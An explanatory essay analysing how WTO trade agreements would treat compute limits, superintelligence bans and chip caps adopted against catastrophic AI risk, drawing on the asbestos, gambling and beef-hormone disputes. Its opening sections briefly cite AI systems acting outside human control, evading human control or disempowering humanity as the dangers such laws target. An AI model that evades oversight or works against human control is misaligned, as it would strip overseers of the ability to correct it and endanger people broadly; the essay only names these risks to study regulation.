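# Precaution and scientific uncertainty in trade-law defences of rules against catastrophic AI risk

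## Why would a compute limit or a model ban need a defence in trade law?

The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers the agreements under which more than 160 governments trade with one another. Its members have promised to open their markets to a stated degree, and a member that believes another has broken a promise can complain to a panel, the tribunal that first hears the dispute. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade 1994 (GATT) covers trade in goods, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services, including those a firm supplies online to customers in another country. Both agreements let a government depart from its promises for certain reasons, such as protecting life and health.

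Since 2023 legislators, campaigners and researchers have drafted rules that would limit how large or capable an artificial intelligence (AI) model may be. Some are compute limits, which cap a model's training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it) or the amount of computing hardware in one place. Others are model bans, which prohibit anyone from supplying or using a given model or class of models. Both aim to prevent catastrophic harm, which here means mass loss of life caused by people misusing AI or by AI systems acting outside human control. Nobody has observed such an event, and experts disagree widely about how likely it is.

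A compute limit or model ban would probably shut some foreign product out of the market of the country that adopted it, and the exporting country might complain. No WTO panel appears to have ruled on such a case. Any account of how the law would apply therefore has to rely on older disputes over asbestos, beef and online betting, a small body of scholarship on AI and trade, and inference.

### How a WTO dispute runs

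The complainant, the government that challenges a measure, must first show that the measure breaks a particular obligation. If the respondent, the government that defends the measure, successfully contests that, the case ends and the respondent never has to explain what danger it feared. The respondent has to prove that an exception covers the measure only if the complainant establishes a breach. The Appellate Body, the WTO's standing appeal tribunal, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, set out this division in *US–Wool Shirts and Blouses* (1997), on the ordinary principle that whoever asserts a claim or a defence must prove it.

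The division matters for AI rules because the evidence of catastrophic harm is thin and contested, and the side with the burden of proof loses when the evidence is inconclusive. A government with a doubtful scientific case would much rather win at the first stage, by showing that it has broken no promise, than at the second.

At the second stage, a government can invoke the health exceptions in GATT Article XX(b) and GATS Article XIV(b), which both cover measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". The opening clause of each article withholds the exception from a government that applies its measure so as to discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries in similar conditions, or as a disguised restriction on trade. A panel considers the health paragraph first, including whether a less restrictive measure would have achieved the same aim, and turns to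 the opening clause only if the measure satisfies that paragraph. In *US–Gambling* (2005) the Appellate Body held that decisions on the GATT article are relevant to the GATS one, so a dispute about building materials can bear on a rule about software.

When a country loses a WTO dispute, its law stays in force, but the WTO recommends that the country bring it into line with WTO rules. If the country does nothing, the complainant can obtain permission to retaliate, in an amount that depends on the trade at stake. After *US–Gambling*, an arbitrator set Antigua and Barbuda's entitlement at 21 million dollars a year. A ban that kept the largest American or Chinese AI models out of a rich market would involve far larger sums.

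### Rules in force and rules on the table

The best-known compute threshold is in the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. Unless the provider rebuts the presumption, it must evaluate and test the model, mitigate the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A firm that meets these duties may sell a model of any size in the EU. Since August 2026, though, the European Commission has had powers to enforce the duties. It can call on a provider to restrict a model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it, and can fine a provider that refuses. The Commission can therefore close the market to a particular model, whether its provider is foreign or European.

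Proposals for actual ceilings go much lower. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a draft treaty that would set a "Moratorium Threshold" at 10^24 operations, a tenth of the figure in the EU Act, and require safeguards for systems between 10^21 and 10^24. The draft's breadth matters more for trade than the number. States would agree to prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of systems above the threshold, so the ban would cover models that firms already sell. Annual conferences would review the threshold, because better algorithms are expected to make dangerous systems possible with less compute.

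Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, use the same top figure for a different purpose. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that argues for halting the race to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at all cognitive tasks. Their proposed agreement, led by the United States and China, would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. People could keep using existing models. To make the limits verifiable, the agreement would also forbid anyone to hold more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip for AI, and sixteen cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025.

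Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. No one could train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy unreleased ones, until a new federal department had staff and safety rules in place. The threshold would then change each year. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence by capability, including systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds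 that the bill would forbid acquiring or distributing such a system, and would require government authorisation to distribute advanced models. These rules would also apply to models imported from abroad.

The British counterpart, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, contains no figure for training compute. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it in September 2026. More than 70 MPs and peers support it, but the government calls it the wrong approach (Stan 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*), and private members' bills of this kind very rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*). The draft text (ControlAI, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*) would ban any system whose ability to neutralise or circumvent the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police could cause serious damage to national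 security. It would also require suppliers of compute to keep records. Before prescribing precautions for developers, a minister would have to lay a "precautionary assessment" before Parliament, much like the document a trade lawyer would want when defending the regulations. The assessment would have to set out the threat models, explain how each precaution reduces the risk, and give evidence or reasoning that the precautions restrict no more than the threat models require.

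None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. On 1 December Sanders made the case for precaution to the Senate, saying that the experts' fears might turn out to be misplaced but that he would "rather be safe than sorry", as Giella (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. He will try again in January 2027 with a Senate majority behind him, according to Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, though the Trump administration has ruled out even mandatory licensing of new models. Limits on hardware are moving faster at local level. According to Giella, American voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres in the November elections. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would halt construction of new data centres nationwide until Congress legislates on AI safety,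 but it has been in committee since March.

### Three invented measures

Testing each of these texts against trade law would be tedious because they differ in so many details, and most will change before anyone votes on them. The analysis therefore uses three invented measures that isolate the features that matter. A WTO member adopts each measure alone, by ordinary legislation, and says that its purpose is to prevent catastrophic harm.

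| | What it forbids | Nearest real text |
|---|---|---|
| Measure A | The supply, by domestic or foreign firms, of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Miotti's ban above 10^24 |
| Measure B | The supply or use of any model that the government finds able to give material help with mass-casualty weapons or to evade human control, whatever its training compute | Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence |
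| Measure C | Importing for, and installing at, any one site more than a fixed number of AI chips | The 16-chip limit of Scher and colleagues |

The threshold in Measure A is ten times the EU's. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same threshold as Measure A to decide which developers owe transparency duties. Outside estimates put some models already on sale, including xAI's Grok 4, above it, so the measure would affect them as soon as it took effect. The threshold is crude because it doesn't depend on what a model can do. Measure B targets the danger directly, but it works only if somebody can detect that danger. All three measures apply to domestic and foreign firms alike, because a measure that openly favoured local firms would raise no interesting question.

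### Is an AI model a good or a service?

GATT covers goods and GATS covers services, and they impose different obligations, so a panel would have to decide which of the two a model is. The most common case is fairly clearly a service. A customer types a request, and a model running in a data centre abroad computes a reply and sends it back over the internet. GATS calls this cross-border supply. If the developer opens a subsidiary or a data centre in the customer's country, GATS treats that as trade in services too, and calls it commercial presence.

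Downloadable models are harder to classify. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, for anyone to download and run. WTO members have disagreed since the late 1990s about whether digital files of the kind that once came on a disc are goods, services or something else, so the status of weights is unsettled too. A phone or robot with a model inside it is a good. In *EC–Bananas III* (1997), the Appellate Body held that a single measure may affect both a product and the services that distribute it, and that a complainant may then invoke both the goods agreement and the services agreement. A Measure A that covered hosted models, downloads and devices would invite claims under both.

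A complainant's strongest claims under GATS depend on how the restricted service is classified. The duty to treat all foreign members alike applies to nearly every service, but market access and national treatment (the duty to treat foreign services no worse than domestic ones) apply only in the sectors that a member has listed in its schedule of commitments, and only on the terms it wrote there. In a schedule, "None" means that the member keeps no limitations, and "Unbound" means that it has made no commitment. Most schedules follow a list of sectors that the negotiators drew up in 1991, and that list has no entry for AI.

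A panel could classify a general-purpose model under computer services, where data processing is the nearest fit. It could also classify the service by how the customer uses it, putting legal advice from a model under legal services and a generated film under audiovisual services. The choice could decide the case, because the EU and the United States both made commitments on cross-border supply of computer services with no limits listed, whereas the EU made no commitments on audiovisual services. A European ban might therefore break a market access commitment if it applied to a coding model but not if it applied to a video generator.

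In her doctoral thesis, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Soprana (2022) lists this classification among the factors that determine how tightly GATS binds governments, along with AI's effect on the modes of supply and on the comparison of "like" services. She attributes the uncertainty to the technology, which fits awkwardly with rules that governments negotiated in the early 1990s. But the age of a commitment would not be enough to excuse a respondent. In *China–Publications and Audiovisual Products* (2009), China argued that its commitment on distributing sound recordings covered only physical discs. The Appellate Body held that such terms are generic enough for their coverage to change over time, and applied the commitment to music sold over the internet. A complainant would argue that "data processing" is generic in the same way.

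### Measures A and B under the services rules

*US–Gambling* shows how a ban can break a market access promise. Antigua and Barbuda challenged American federal statutes that prohibited the supply of gambling by internet or telephone. The United States had opened "other recreational services (except sporting)" to cross-border supply, but argued that it had never meant to include betting. The Appellate Body read the entry with the help of the 1991 list and found that it covered gambling, regardless of what American negotiators had privately intended.

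The part of the ruling that matters for AI concerns GATS Article XVI, which lists the limits that a member may not keep in a sector it has opened, including numerical quotas on suppliers and limits on the total number of service operations. The American statutes contained no number, but the Appellate Body reasoned that a government which allows no suppliers has set a quota of zero. It thought it would be odd for the agreement to forbid a quota of five while permitting a complete ban.

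A respondent defending Measure A or B would point out that the American ban closed a whole route of supply, while these measures leave the route open to every model below the threshold or outside the definition. The respondent would therefore call them quality standards, like a rule that electrical goods must not catch fire, and GATS treats standards far more leniently than quotas. Donald Regan's *A Gambling Paradox* (2007) argues more broadly that a ban applying equally to domestic and foreign suppliers is not a quota at all. The complainant would cite the panel report in *US–Gambling*, which treated a ban on even one means of delivery as a quota of zero for that means. No decision has dealt with a ban on only those versions of a service that have certain properties, and a panel could go either way.

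The figure of 10^26 in Measure A probably does not make it more exposed under Article XVI. The article covers limits on quantities such as the number of suppliers, transactions or output, while the figure describes how a developer made the model. A footnote also excludes limits on the inputs to a service from the rule on output, and training compute is clearly an input. But Measure A also forbids the sale of the resulting model, which brings it close to *US–Gambling*.

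The complainant could also claim a breach of national treatment. Both measures are worded the same for domestic and foreign firms, but GATS Article XVII also covers formally identical treatment that shifts competition in favour of domestic firms. Suppose that the respondent's own developers have never trained anything above 10^25 operations, while every model above 10^26 comes from the United States or China. Measure A would then take foreign models off the market and leave domestic ones untouched. That breaks the rule only if the larger and smaller models are "like" services, and here the danger they pose may count, as it did for asbestos. If they are alike, the government's reasons don't count at this stage, because the Appellate Body held in *Argentina–Financial Services* (2016) that a panel judging less favourable treatment looks at the effect on competition and leaves the regulator's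 concerns to the exceptions. Measure B is safer on this point as long as the government tests domestic and foreign models equally strictly.

The duty to treat foreign members alike can support a similar claim, and it does not depend on commitments in the same way. If the threshold covered American models but not French ones, the United States could complain even against a member that had made no commitments on computer services.

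The closest scholarship is on the EU Act. In *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (2024), Soprana examined the Act's list of prohibited AI systems, which includes certain manipulative systems and social scoring, and concluded that the list could conflict with both GATS and the WTO's agreement on product standards. This is the best available support for thinking that Measure B needs a defence, since Measure B also bans AI systems according to what they do. It is of limited help with the defence itself, because the EU prohibits those systems mainly to protect rights, a purpose that fits better under the exception for public morals than under the one for health.

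A government that expected to lose could renegotiate its commitments instead of litigating. GATS lets a member withdraw a commitment if it compensates the members affected, and the United States began that process for gambling in 2007. Withdrawing a commitment on computer services would require far more compensation, because much of the software trade relies on it.

### Measure C and the rules on goods

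Measure C is more obviously open to challenge because chips are goods. GATT Article XI prohibits import restrictions other than duties, taxes and charges, whether a government imposes them through quotas, licences or other means. A rule that caps how many chips a site may import looks like a quota.

The respondent could reply that its cap applies to each site and doesn't limit the country's total imports, since a firm could import any number of chips by spreading them across enough buildings. A similar argument failed in *Colombia–Ports of Entry* (2009). Colombia let certain textiles and shoes from Panama enter only at Bogotá and Barranquilla but did not limit the quantity, and the panel still found a restriction because the rule made importing harder. The burden would be heavier for AI chips because developers of large models want their chips together, and the measure is meant to slow training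 by splitting them up.

The government might avoid this difficulty by redrafting Measure C, which covers both importing and installing chips. If it dropped the import part and limited only how many chips anyone may run at one site, wherever the chips came from, the measure would become an internal rule on the use of a product. GATT Article III allows such rules if they treat imported goods no worse than like domestic ones. Few countries make advanced AI chips, and a country that makes none has no domestic chip to favour. A panel would probably assess the rule under Article III, and the respondent would then have a fair chance of winning without any exception. This is inference, and a complainant would argue that a limit on use which keeps chips out of the country is in effect an import restriction. Still, a government with weak evidence of harm has good reason to write the measure this way,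 because it might not need an exception.

A third agreement, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, applies to technical regulations, which are mandatory rules that lay down a product's characteristics or related production methods. It covers only goods, so it does not apply to a model that customers reach over the internet. It could apply to a rule that no phone, car or medical device may contain a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, if a panel accepted that training compute is a production method related to the device. In *EC–Seal Products* (2014), the Appellate Body left open what counts as a related production method. Measure C would probably fall outside the agreement, because a limit on the number of chips in a building sets no requirements for the chips themselves. The EU notified its draft AI Act under the agreement in 2021. Where the agreement applies, the order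 of proof changes in the respondent's favour, because the complainant must prove that the measure restricts trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim. Article 2.2 lists protecting human health or safety and meeting national security requirements among those aims.

### A limit on training at home

A government might ban only training, so that nobody on its territory may train a model using more than 10^26 operations, but anyone may import chips and buy or resell access to foreign models. Trade commitments concern the treatment of foreign goods, services and suppliers, and under this ban foreign models enter as before. A foreign developer with a laboratory in the country faces the same limit as its local rivals. The country will have fewer large models to export, but GATT's rule on export restrictions is generally read as letting a government limit what its own industry produces.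 On this reading the ban does not restrict trade, and the government does not have to prove anything about AI risk at the WTO.

Developers often rent their computing from cloud companies, which sell compute as a service. A ceiling on training runs therefore limits a service that foreign cloud companies may have a right to supply. The footnote on inputs is less help here, because the computing is now the output. A complainant could base an argument on this, but it would still have to show that limiting the size of one job limits the total quantity of service, when cloud companies remain free to sell as many smaller jobs as they like.

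A purely domestic limit does little to reduce the danger. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A pause by a smaller country would have almost no effect on world AI development, and its people could still use, and be harmed by, models trained elsewhere. So a government that takes catastrophic harm seriously has a reason to add a ban on supply (Measure A) or to restrict chip exports to countries that refuse to join, which Scher and colleagues also want. Export controls again raise a problem under GATT Article XI, and governments usually defend them under the separate exceptions for national security.

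The limit on training is still useful alongside the ban on supply, because each helps to defend the other in a dispute. In *US–Gambling* the United States persuaded the Appellate Body that its statutes were necessary to protect public morals, but it still lost because another federal statute appeared to let American companies take bets on horse races over the internet. A government that kept out foreign models trained with more than 10^26 operations while its own laboratories went on training such models would have the same problem with the opening clause of GATS Article XIV.

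## How much proof of danger did EC–Asbestos require?

In *EC–Asbestos*, a government successfully defended a total product ban under the health exception in GATT Article XX(b), the first time any government had done so at the WTO. This makes the case the obvious precedent for defending Measure A or Measure B. But asbestos had been killing people for decades, which nobody in the case denied. A government defending an AI ban needs to know how far the ruling would apply without comparable evidence of harm.

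### The ban and the evidence

Asbestos is a group of minerals whose fibres resist heat and chemicals, and industry used them in cement, insulation and brake linings. A French decree of 24 December 1996 banned making, importing or selling asbestos fibres, or any product containing them, from the start of 1997. France allowed temporary exceptions only for chrysotile (white asbestos) where no safer substitute could do the same job reliably, and it reviewed these exceptions every year.

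By its own figures, Canada had been selling France between 20,000 and 40,000 tonnes of chrysotile a year, more than two thirds of French imports, but in 1997 it sold 18 tonnes. In 1998 it brought its complaint against the European Communities, the name the European Union then used at the WTO. The panel's report, the WTO's *European Communities* (2000), summarises the arguments.

Canada accepted that asbestos could be deadly, but argued that the French deaths came from past uses, mainly the spraying of crumbly asbestos as fireproofing. It said that modern products lock chrysotile fibres into hard cement, where they pose no detectable risk, and that people who cut or drilled the cement could protect themselves with special tools, respirators and proper cleaning, which it called "controlled use". It also said that France had banned all asbestos only to calm a frightened public.

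Brazil, another exporter of chrysotile, supported Canada as a third party and criticised the report by INSERM, the French medical research institute, on which France had relied. According to the WTO panel's summary, Brazil complained that INSERM had no direct data on the low exposures that modern products cause. INSERM had instead extrapolated from heavy past exposures, assuming that risk falls in proportion to the dose, with no safe level. Brazil quoted INSERM's own description of its estimates as "plausible, though uncertain".

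The panel consulted four scientists, Drs Henderson, Infante, de Klerk and Musk, after asking five institutions and both parties for advice on whom to choose. Canada objected to none of them. All four said that chrysotile fibres and chrysotile cement endanger health. International bodies agreed about the fibres, and the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed chrysotile as a proven carcinogen since 1977. The cancers, of the lung and of the lining around it, killed nearly everyone who developed them.

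The panel concluded that France's ban breached GATT by treating Canadian asbestos worse than competing French products, but that Article XX(b) justified it. Canada appealed the finding on Article XX(b), and the European Communities appealed the finding of breach. In the WTO's *European Communities* (2001), the Appellate Body reversed the finding of breach and upheld the finding on Article XX(b), so France kept its ban.

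### Showing that a risk existed

A measure can "protect" life only if something threatens it, so the WTO panel first asked whether chrysotile posed a risk. The European Communities had to make a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to win unless Canada rebutted it. The panel assessed whether the evidence was sufficient and declined to arbitrate between scientists. Several times it framed sufficiency as a question of what an official responsible for public health might reasonably conclude.

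The danger was easier to prove for raw asbestos fibres than for asbestos cement. The experts agreed that intact cement releases few fibres as it ages, and that the danger comes when somebody works on it. The European Communities cited a roofer who used a grinder on asbestos-cement sheeting in the open air and was exposed to a peak of 41 fibres per millilitre of air, when the French limit before the ban was 0.1. Building workers and people doing their own repairs would each run a smaller risk than factory workers had, but there were far more of them.

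The experts confirmed that nobody had studied building workers as a group. The best evidence on chrysotile came from textile workers in Charleston, South Carolina. Canada preferred studies of Quebec miners and mill workers, which showed less harm, but the experts thought the Charleston study was sound and doubted some of the Quebec exposure data. They said nobody had found a level of exposure below which chrysotile causes no cancer. The panel accepted the inference from textile workers to builders and concluded that the evidence "tends to show" a risk from handling chrysotile cement, rather than the absence of one.

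EC–Asbestos set a fairly low bar, mainly because the European Communities had to show only that a risk existed. A risk can exist even if most people exposed to it come to no harm, and most people who drill into an asbestos tile will never get cancer from it. Under the same test, a respondent defending an AI ban would have to show that models of the banned kind carry some real chance of causing catastrophic harm, but not that a catastrophe was likely.

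The words "tends to show" are the panel's, though, and the Appellate Body never adopted them as a legal test. Canada argued that the panel had misjudged seven pieces of evidence. The Appellate Body replied that weighing evidence is the panel's job and that it would step in only if a panel had exceeded its discretion. It found no sign of that, since the panel's conclusion matched what all four scientists had said. It added that the panel had a more than sufficient basis for finding a significant risk, so it didn't have to say how much evidence would be enough.

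The Appellate Body's deference to panels on evidence would also help whichever side had won there. If a panel found the evidence of catastrophic AI harm too weak, that finding would be as hard to overturn as the asbestos panel's findings were.

### Why France could choose a ban

A respondent that has shown a risk must then show that its measure is necessary. On this point, Canada objected that the panel had never measured the danger from chrysotile cement and had simply trusted the "hypotheses" of the French authorities. The Appellate Body answered that Article XX(b) does not require a risk to be quantified, as it had already held for food safety measures in *EC–Hormones* (1998). A government may describe a risk in words. The panel had done so by finding that the diseases linked to chrysotile were very serious and that, except for the lung disease asbestosis, nobody had identified a safe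 level or duration of exposure.

EC–Asbestos does not require a respondent to quantify the risk. This is one of the case's most useful holdings for AI rules, because no one can defend a precise probability of catastrophe. The size of the risk still matters, though. The panel remarked that less vigorous measures might have been enough if the hazard had turned out smaller than the European Communities alleged. A respondent defending a ban therefore has to persuade a panel that the danger is grave enough to justify one.

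Canada also challenged France's aim, which the panel had accepted was to halt the spread of asbestos-related disease. Canada argued that a ban would merely push people towards substitute fibres whose effects nobody fully understood. The Appellate Body held that every WTO member may decide how much protection it wants. France had chosen a complete halt, and its decree was designed to achieve that and capable of doing so. The substitutes might carry some risk, but the evidence showed that they were less risky than chrysotile, and a government may stop the sale of a highly risky product while allowing a less risky one. The panel had also reasoned that if governments had to wait for certainty about every substitute before acting on a definite risk, they could hardly legislate on health at all.

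Controlled use failed as an alternative largely because of the aim France had chosen. Canada argued that a government can reject a less restrictive alternative only if it is impossible to carry out, but the Appellate Body disagreed. It held that whether an alternative is reasonably available depends on several things, including how difficult it is to carry out, how far it would achieve the aim and how important the aim is. It described protecting people from the well-known and deadly effects of asbestos as "both vital and important in the highest degree", and concluded that France could not reasonably be expected to adopt any alternative that would let the risk it wanted to halt continue.

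Controlled use failed that test on the facts. The international standard that Canada relied on permitted more exposure than France had allowed even before the ban. Even in industries where employers could control conditions closely, one expert saw a significant remaining risk of disease. The precautions would be hard to enforce on building sites, where workers come and go and often lack training, and impossible to enforce on householders drilling at home. The panel nevertheless said that a country with advanced labour laws and specialised inspectors should expect to spend money and staff on its health aims, and that a measure can be available even if another is easier to administer.

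This reasoning could let a government win by definition. If it announces that it will tolerate no risk, every alternative short of a ban fails because it leaves some risk. The argument was not circular in *EC–Asbestos* because the panel had first found a serious danger to a large part of the French population and had evidence that controlled use would leave people exposed. Without those findings, France's choice to halt the risk completely would have done little to justify its ban.

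The panel was also satisfied that the decree met the conditions in the opening clause of Article XX. The ban made no distinction by country of origin, and Canada did not claim that French officials were applying it unfairly. Canada's account of public panic helped France, because the panel found it hard to see how a decree adopted in great haste could also be a premeditated plan to favour French industry. The panel also saw nothing in the figures to suggest that French makers of substitutes had gained enough to make the ban look protectionist. A government that banned large AI models during a public scare could make the same argument, provided that its own firms had not gained too much from the ban.

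### Siding with a minority of scientists

Canada's last objection concerned the standard of proof. It argued that when scientific evidence conflicts, a panel must decide which side's evidence has greater weight, and that its own studies, including some showing no extra risk for garage mechanics, would then have prevailed. The European Communities answered that such a rule would stop governments from acting on divergent scientific opinions. It also denied that it was relying on such opinions, since the four experts and every international institution that had assessed asbestos supported it.

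The Appellate Body applied to Article XX(b) the principle from *EC–Hormones* that responsible governments may act in good faith on a divergent opinion from qualified and respected sources. A government setting health policy does not have to follow the majority of scientists automatically, so a panel need not decide a case under the exception by the "preponderant" weight of the evidence.

Because experts are so divided over catastrophic AI harm, respondents are likely to cite this passage early in their submissions, but it has limits. The source must be scientific as well as respected, so a warning from a famous researcher would need some analysis behind it. The passage also lets panels depart from the majority view without obliging them to accept whatever a qualified minority believes. The European Communities never needed to rely on a minority view, because the scientists before the panel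 agreed with its position. Canada was the party asking the panel to favour contested studies. *EC–Asbestos* allows a government to rely on a minority view but contains no example of one strong enough to support a ban.

### Dangerous and safer fibres as "like" products

The danger of asbestos also counted at an earlier stage, when Canada had to show that chrysotile was "like" competing French products to establish a breach of GATT Article III. Canada pointed to three substitutes that remained legal: polyvinyl alcohol, cellulose and glass fibres. The panel found chrysotile "like" these substitutes because they could replace it in some uses. It refused to consider that chrysotile causes cancer, reasoning that health belongs under the Article XX(b) exception and that a government could escape the exception's conditions if it could raise health earlier.

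The Appellate Body reversed this. Panels usually compare products by their physical properties, uses, customs classification, and consumers' tastes and habits, and the Appellate Body thought that health risk could matter to the first and last of these. Causing cancer was a defining physical property of chrysotile that the substitutes lacked, at least to the same degree. It would probably also affect the immediate buyers, who were manufacturers and had to consider lawsuits, the cost of safety procedures and customers avoiding the product.

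Because the fibres differed so much physically, the Appellate Body placed a "very heavy burden" on Canada to show that they competed. Canada failed to meet it because it had offered no evidence about consumers' tastes, which it considered irrelevant. It also failed for cement products, even though a tile made with chrysotile and one made with cellulose fall under the same customs heading and serve much the same purpose.

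One of the three members hearing the appeal wrote a separate, anonymous statement. This member would have declared outright that chrysotile is not like the substitutes, because the evidence that it causes cancer was "practically overwhelming" and no evidence about markets could plausibly outweigh it. The member also doubted that likeness should be a fundamentally economic question, but left that for another case. The statement was confined to chrysotile and these three fibres, and the member expressly rejected the idea that every health risk, whatever its kind or degree, would make two products unlike.

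A respondent defending Measure A would find this route difficult, although the complainant would still have to prove likeness. Canada faced a heavy burden because chrysotile was a known carcinogen, and no comparable finding exists for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Evidence of customer preferences would also help little. Someone who saws asbestos cement breathes the dust, so buyers have a selfish reason to avoid it. A catastrophe caused by an AI model would fall on everyone, including people who had never used it, so a customer has no comparable reason to choose a smaller model over a larger one. If customers switch freely between the two, the market evidence points towards likeness whatever the danger. Measure B is a little easier to defend because it bans models for what they can do, and a tested ability to help with mass-casualty weapons is at least a property of the product.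 This route does not help Measure C, because an imported chip is no more dangerous than an identical chip made at home.

By this point the Appellate Body had found that Canada had not proved a breach, so France no longer needed the exception. It examined Article XX(b) anyway because Canada had appealed on it, and WTO procedure requires the Appellate Body to address each issue that the parties raise. The findings on Article XX(b) were therefore unnecessary to the result. A complainant in an AI dispute could point this out, but doing so would probably not help much, because the Appellate Body relied on the same reasoning again in *Brazil–Retreaded Tyres* (2007).

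Two other rulings in the case bear on AI rules. The Appellate Body held that the decree as a whole was a technical regulation under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, although it did not decide Canada's claims under that agreement. This gives some support to treating a ban on devices that contain a large model as a technical regulation too. The Appellate Body also confirmed that a government can face a claim for lost trade benefits even when its health measure is lawful. Canada had made such a claim, arguing that it could not have foreseen a ban when it negotiated tariff cuts. The European Communities pointed to the 1977 cancer listing and to earlier bans in other European countries, and the panel found that Canada had not established its claim.

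An exporter of AI models might do better than Canada did with a non-violation claim, which GATS also allows, because hardly anyone negotiating computer services commitments in the early 1990s can have expected a government to ban software for fear of mass death. A successful claim normally leads to compensation, and the government may keep its measure.

### How far the ruling reaches

Part of the Appellate Body's decision is a rule that any respondent can use, but the rest is a conclusion about asbestos. A government that feared an unproven harm would need its own evidence to support an equivalent conclusion.

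| Holding | What it rested on | Use for an unproven harm |
|---|---|---|
| Each government chooses its level of protection | A right that neither side disputed | Applies in full, once the government has shown a risk |
| A government need not quantify the risk | The law, following *EC–Hormones* | Applies in full |
| A government may act on a qualified minority opinion | The law, following *EC–Hormones* | Applies, but France did not have to use it |
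| An alternative that continues the risk is no alternative | A legal rule, plus findings that controlled use left people exposed | The rule applies; the government needs its own findings |
| Chrysotile cement poses a risk | Four experts in agreement and decades of disease | Depends on the evidence |
| A government may ban the riskier product and allow the safer one | Expert comparison of the fibres | Depends on evidence that the banned models are more dangerous |
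| Nobody had shown chrysotile to be "like" the substitutes | Its status as a known carcinogen | Depends on the evidence |

The comparison between riskier and safer products could be a particular problem for Measure A. France could point to experts who had examined both chrysotile and its substitutes. A government with a compute limit would have to explain why a model trained with 11 × 10^25 operations is more dangerous than one trained with 9 × 10^25. It might reasonably answer that any threshold needs a number and that risk rises broadly with scale, but the European Communities, whose ban covered every kind of asbestos, didn't have to make such a claim about the evidence.

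The respondent's best reply is that the asbestos evidence was less complete than it now seems. When the panel ruled, nobody had studied builders, and the belief that tiny doses can kill came from a model fitted to much larger doses. Brazil raised this objection, but the panel still accepted that a health official could reasonably see a real risk to people exposed only occasionally. The panel therefore allowed a government to ban a product because of harm that nobody had measured in the people it wanted to protect.

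The complainant would answer that the panel was reasoning from one group of people to another about a substance that had already killed. Doctors had traced familiar diseases to the fibres, and the open questions were how much exposure caused disease and whether careful handling could prevent it. Canada itself did not dispute that chrysotile causes lung cancer. With catastrophic AI harm there is no first group of victims to reason from, and the complainant would dispute whether the danger exists at all. The complainant's argument seems stronger, because the panel accepted gaps in the evidence only after it had found a known cause of death. Both the panel's "definite risk" and the Appellate Body's "well-known" risks describe that kind of danger.

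EC–Asbestos does not put an unproven harm outside Article XX(b). The Appellate Body never said that people must have died before a government may act, and it did not have to decide how speculative a danger can be and still count as a risk. It had faced a version of that problem three years earlier, when the European Communities defended a ban on hormone-treated beef with much weaker evidence.

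## What did the beef hormones disputes decide about precaution?

The European Communities banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones because it feared that the meat could cause cancer. The international experts who had studied the question thought the meat was safe if farmers used the hormones properly. The United States and Canada challenged the ban. The WTO Appellate Body's *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998) ruled against the ban in the first dispute, *EC–Hormones*. The WTO Appellate Body's *United States* (2008), on the later dispute *US–Continued Suspension*, left open whether a revised ban was legal.

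Both disputes centred on the SPS Agreement, the WTO agreement on food safety and animal and plant health. It doesn't cover software or chips, so Measures A, B and C fall outside it. The rulings still matter for those measures because the Appellate Body took two of its holdings in *EC–Asbestos* from the first hormones report, and because it has seldom said as much elsewhere about what a government may do while the science is unsettled.

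### The ban and the duties it had to meet

Farmers give cattle hormones to make them grow faster. The dispute concerned six of these hormones: oestradiol-17β, progesterone and testosterone, which occur naturally, and the synthetic hormones trenbolone acetate, zeranol and melengestrol acetate (MGA). In 1981 the European Communities banned the use of such substances on farm animals and the sale of meat from treated animals, but let member states continue to allow five of the six for growth while it studied them. It ended that exception in 1988. Member states could still authorise natural hormones for treating sick animals or managing breeding, under a vet's supervision. The ban applied to both European and imported beef, though American and Canadian farmers had used the hormones far more than European farmers.

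The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, had adopted standards for five of the hormones. It relied on JECFA, an expert committee of the UN's food and health agencies, which had found them safe for promoting growth if farmers followed good veterinary practice. The European Communities wanted more protection than these standards gave, and four provisions of the SPS Agreement governed whether that was allowed.

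| Provision | What it requires or allows |
|---|---|
| Article 2.2 | A health measure must go no further than necessary, rest on scientific principles and not stay in force without sufficient scientific evidence, except as Article 5.7 allows |
| Article 3.3 | A government may aim for more protection than international standards give, if it has a scientific justification or follows the rules on risk in Article 5 |
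| Article 5.1 | A government must base its measure on a risk assessment, as appropriate to the circumstances |
| Article 5.7 | Where relevant scientific evidence is insufficient, a government may act provisionally on the information it has, while it looks for more |

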